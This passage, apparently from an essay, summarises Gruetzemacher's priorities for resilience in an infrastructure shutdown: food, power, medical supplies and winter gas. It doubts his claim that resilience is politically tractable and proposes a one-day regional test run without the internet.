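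Gruetzemacher prioritizes food, power and medical supplies. Food is probably the easiest to start with, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Power is the most urgent in a shutdown, because water, refrigeration and medical equipment depend on it. He also points out that losing natural gas could be especially dangerous in cold countries in winter.

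He calls resilience "politically tractable", but his own account gives some reason to doubt this. He says that no state has acted on the research into emergency food supplies, and that it is unclear whether American plans could cope with a nationwide loss of infrastructure. Spare equipment and stocks cost money every year, and voters rarely see the benefit. Governments could begin with a relatively cheap test, such as having one region's hospitals, food distributors and power company work for a day without the internet and record what stops working.
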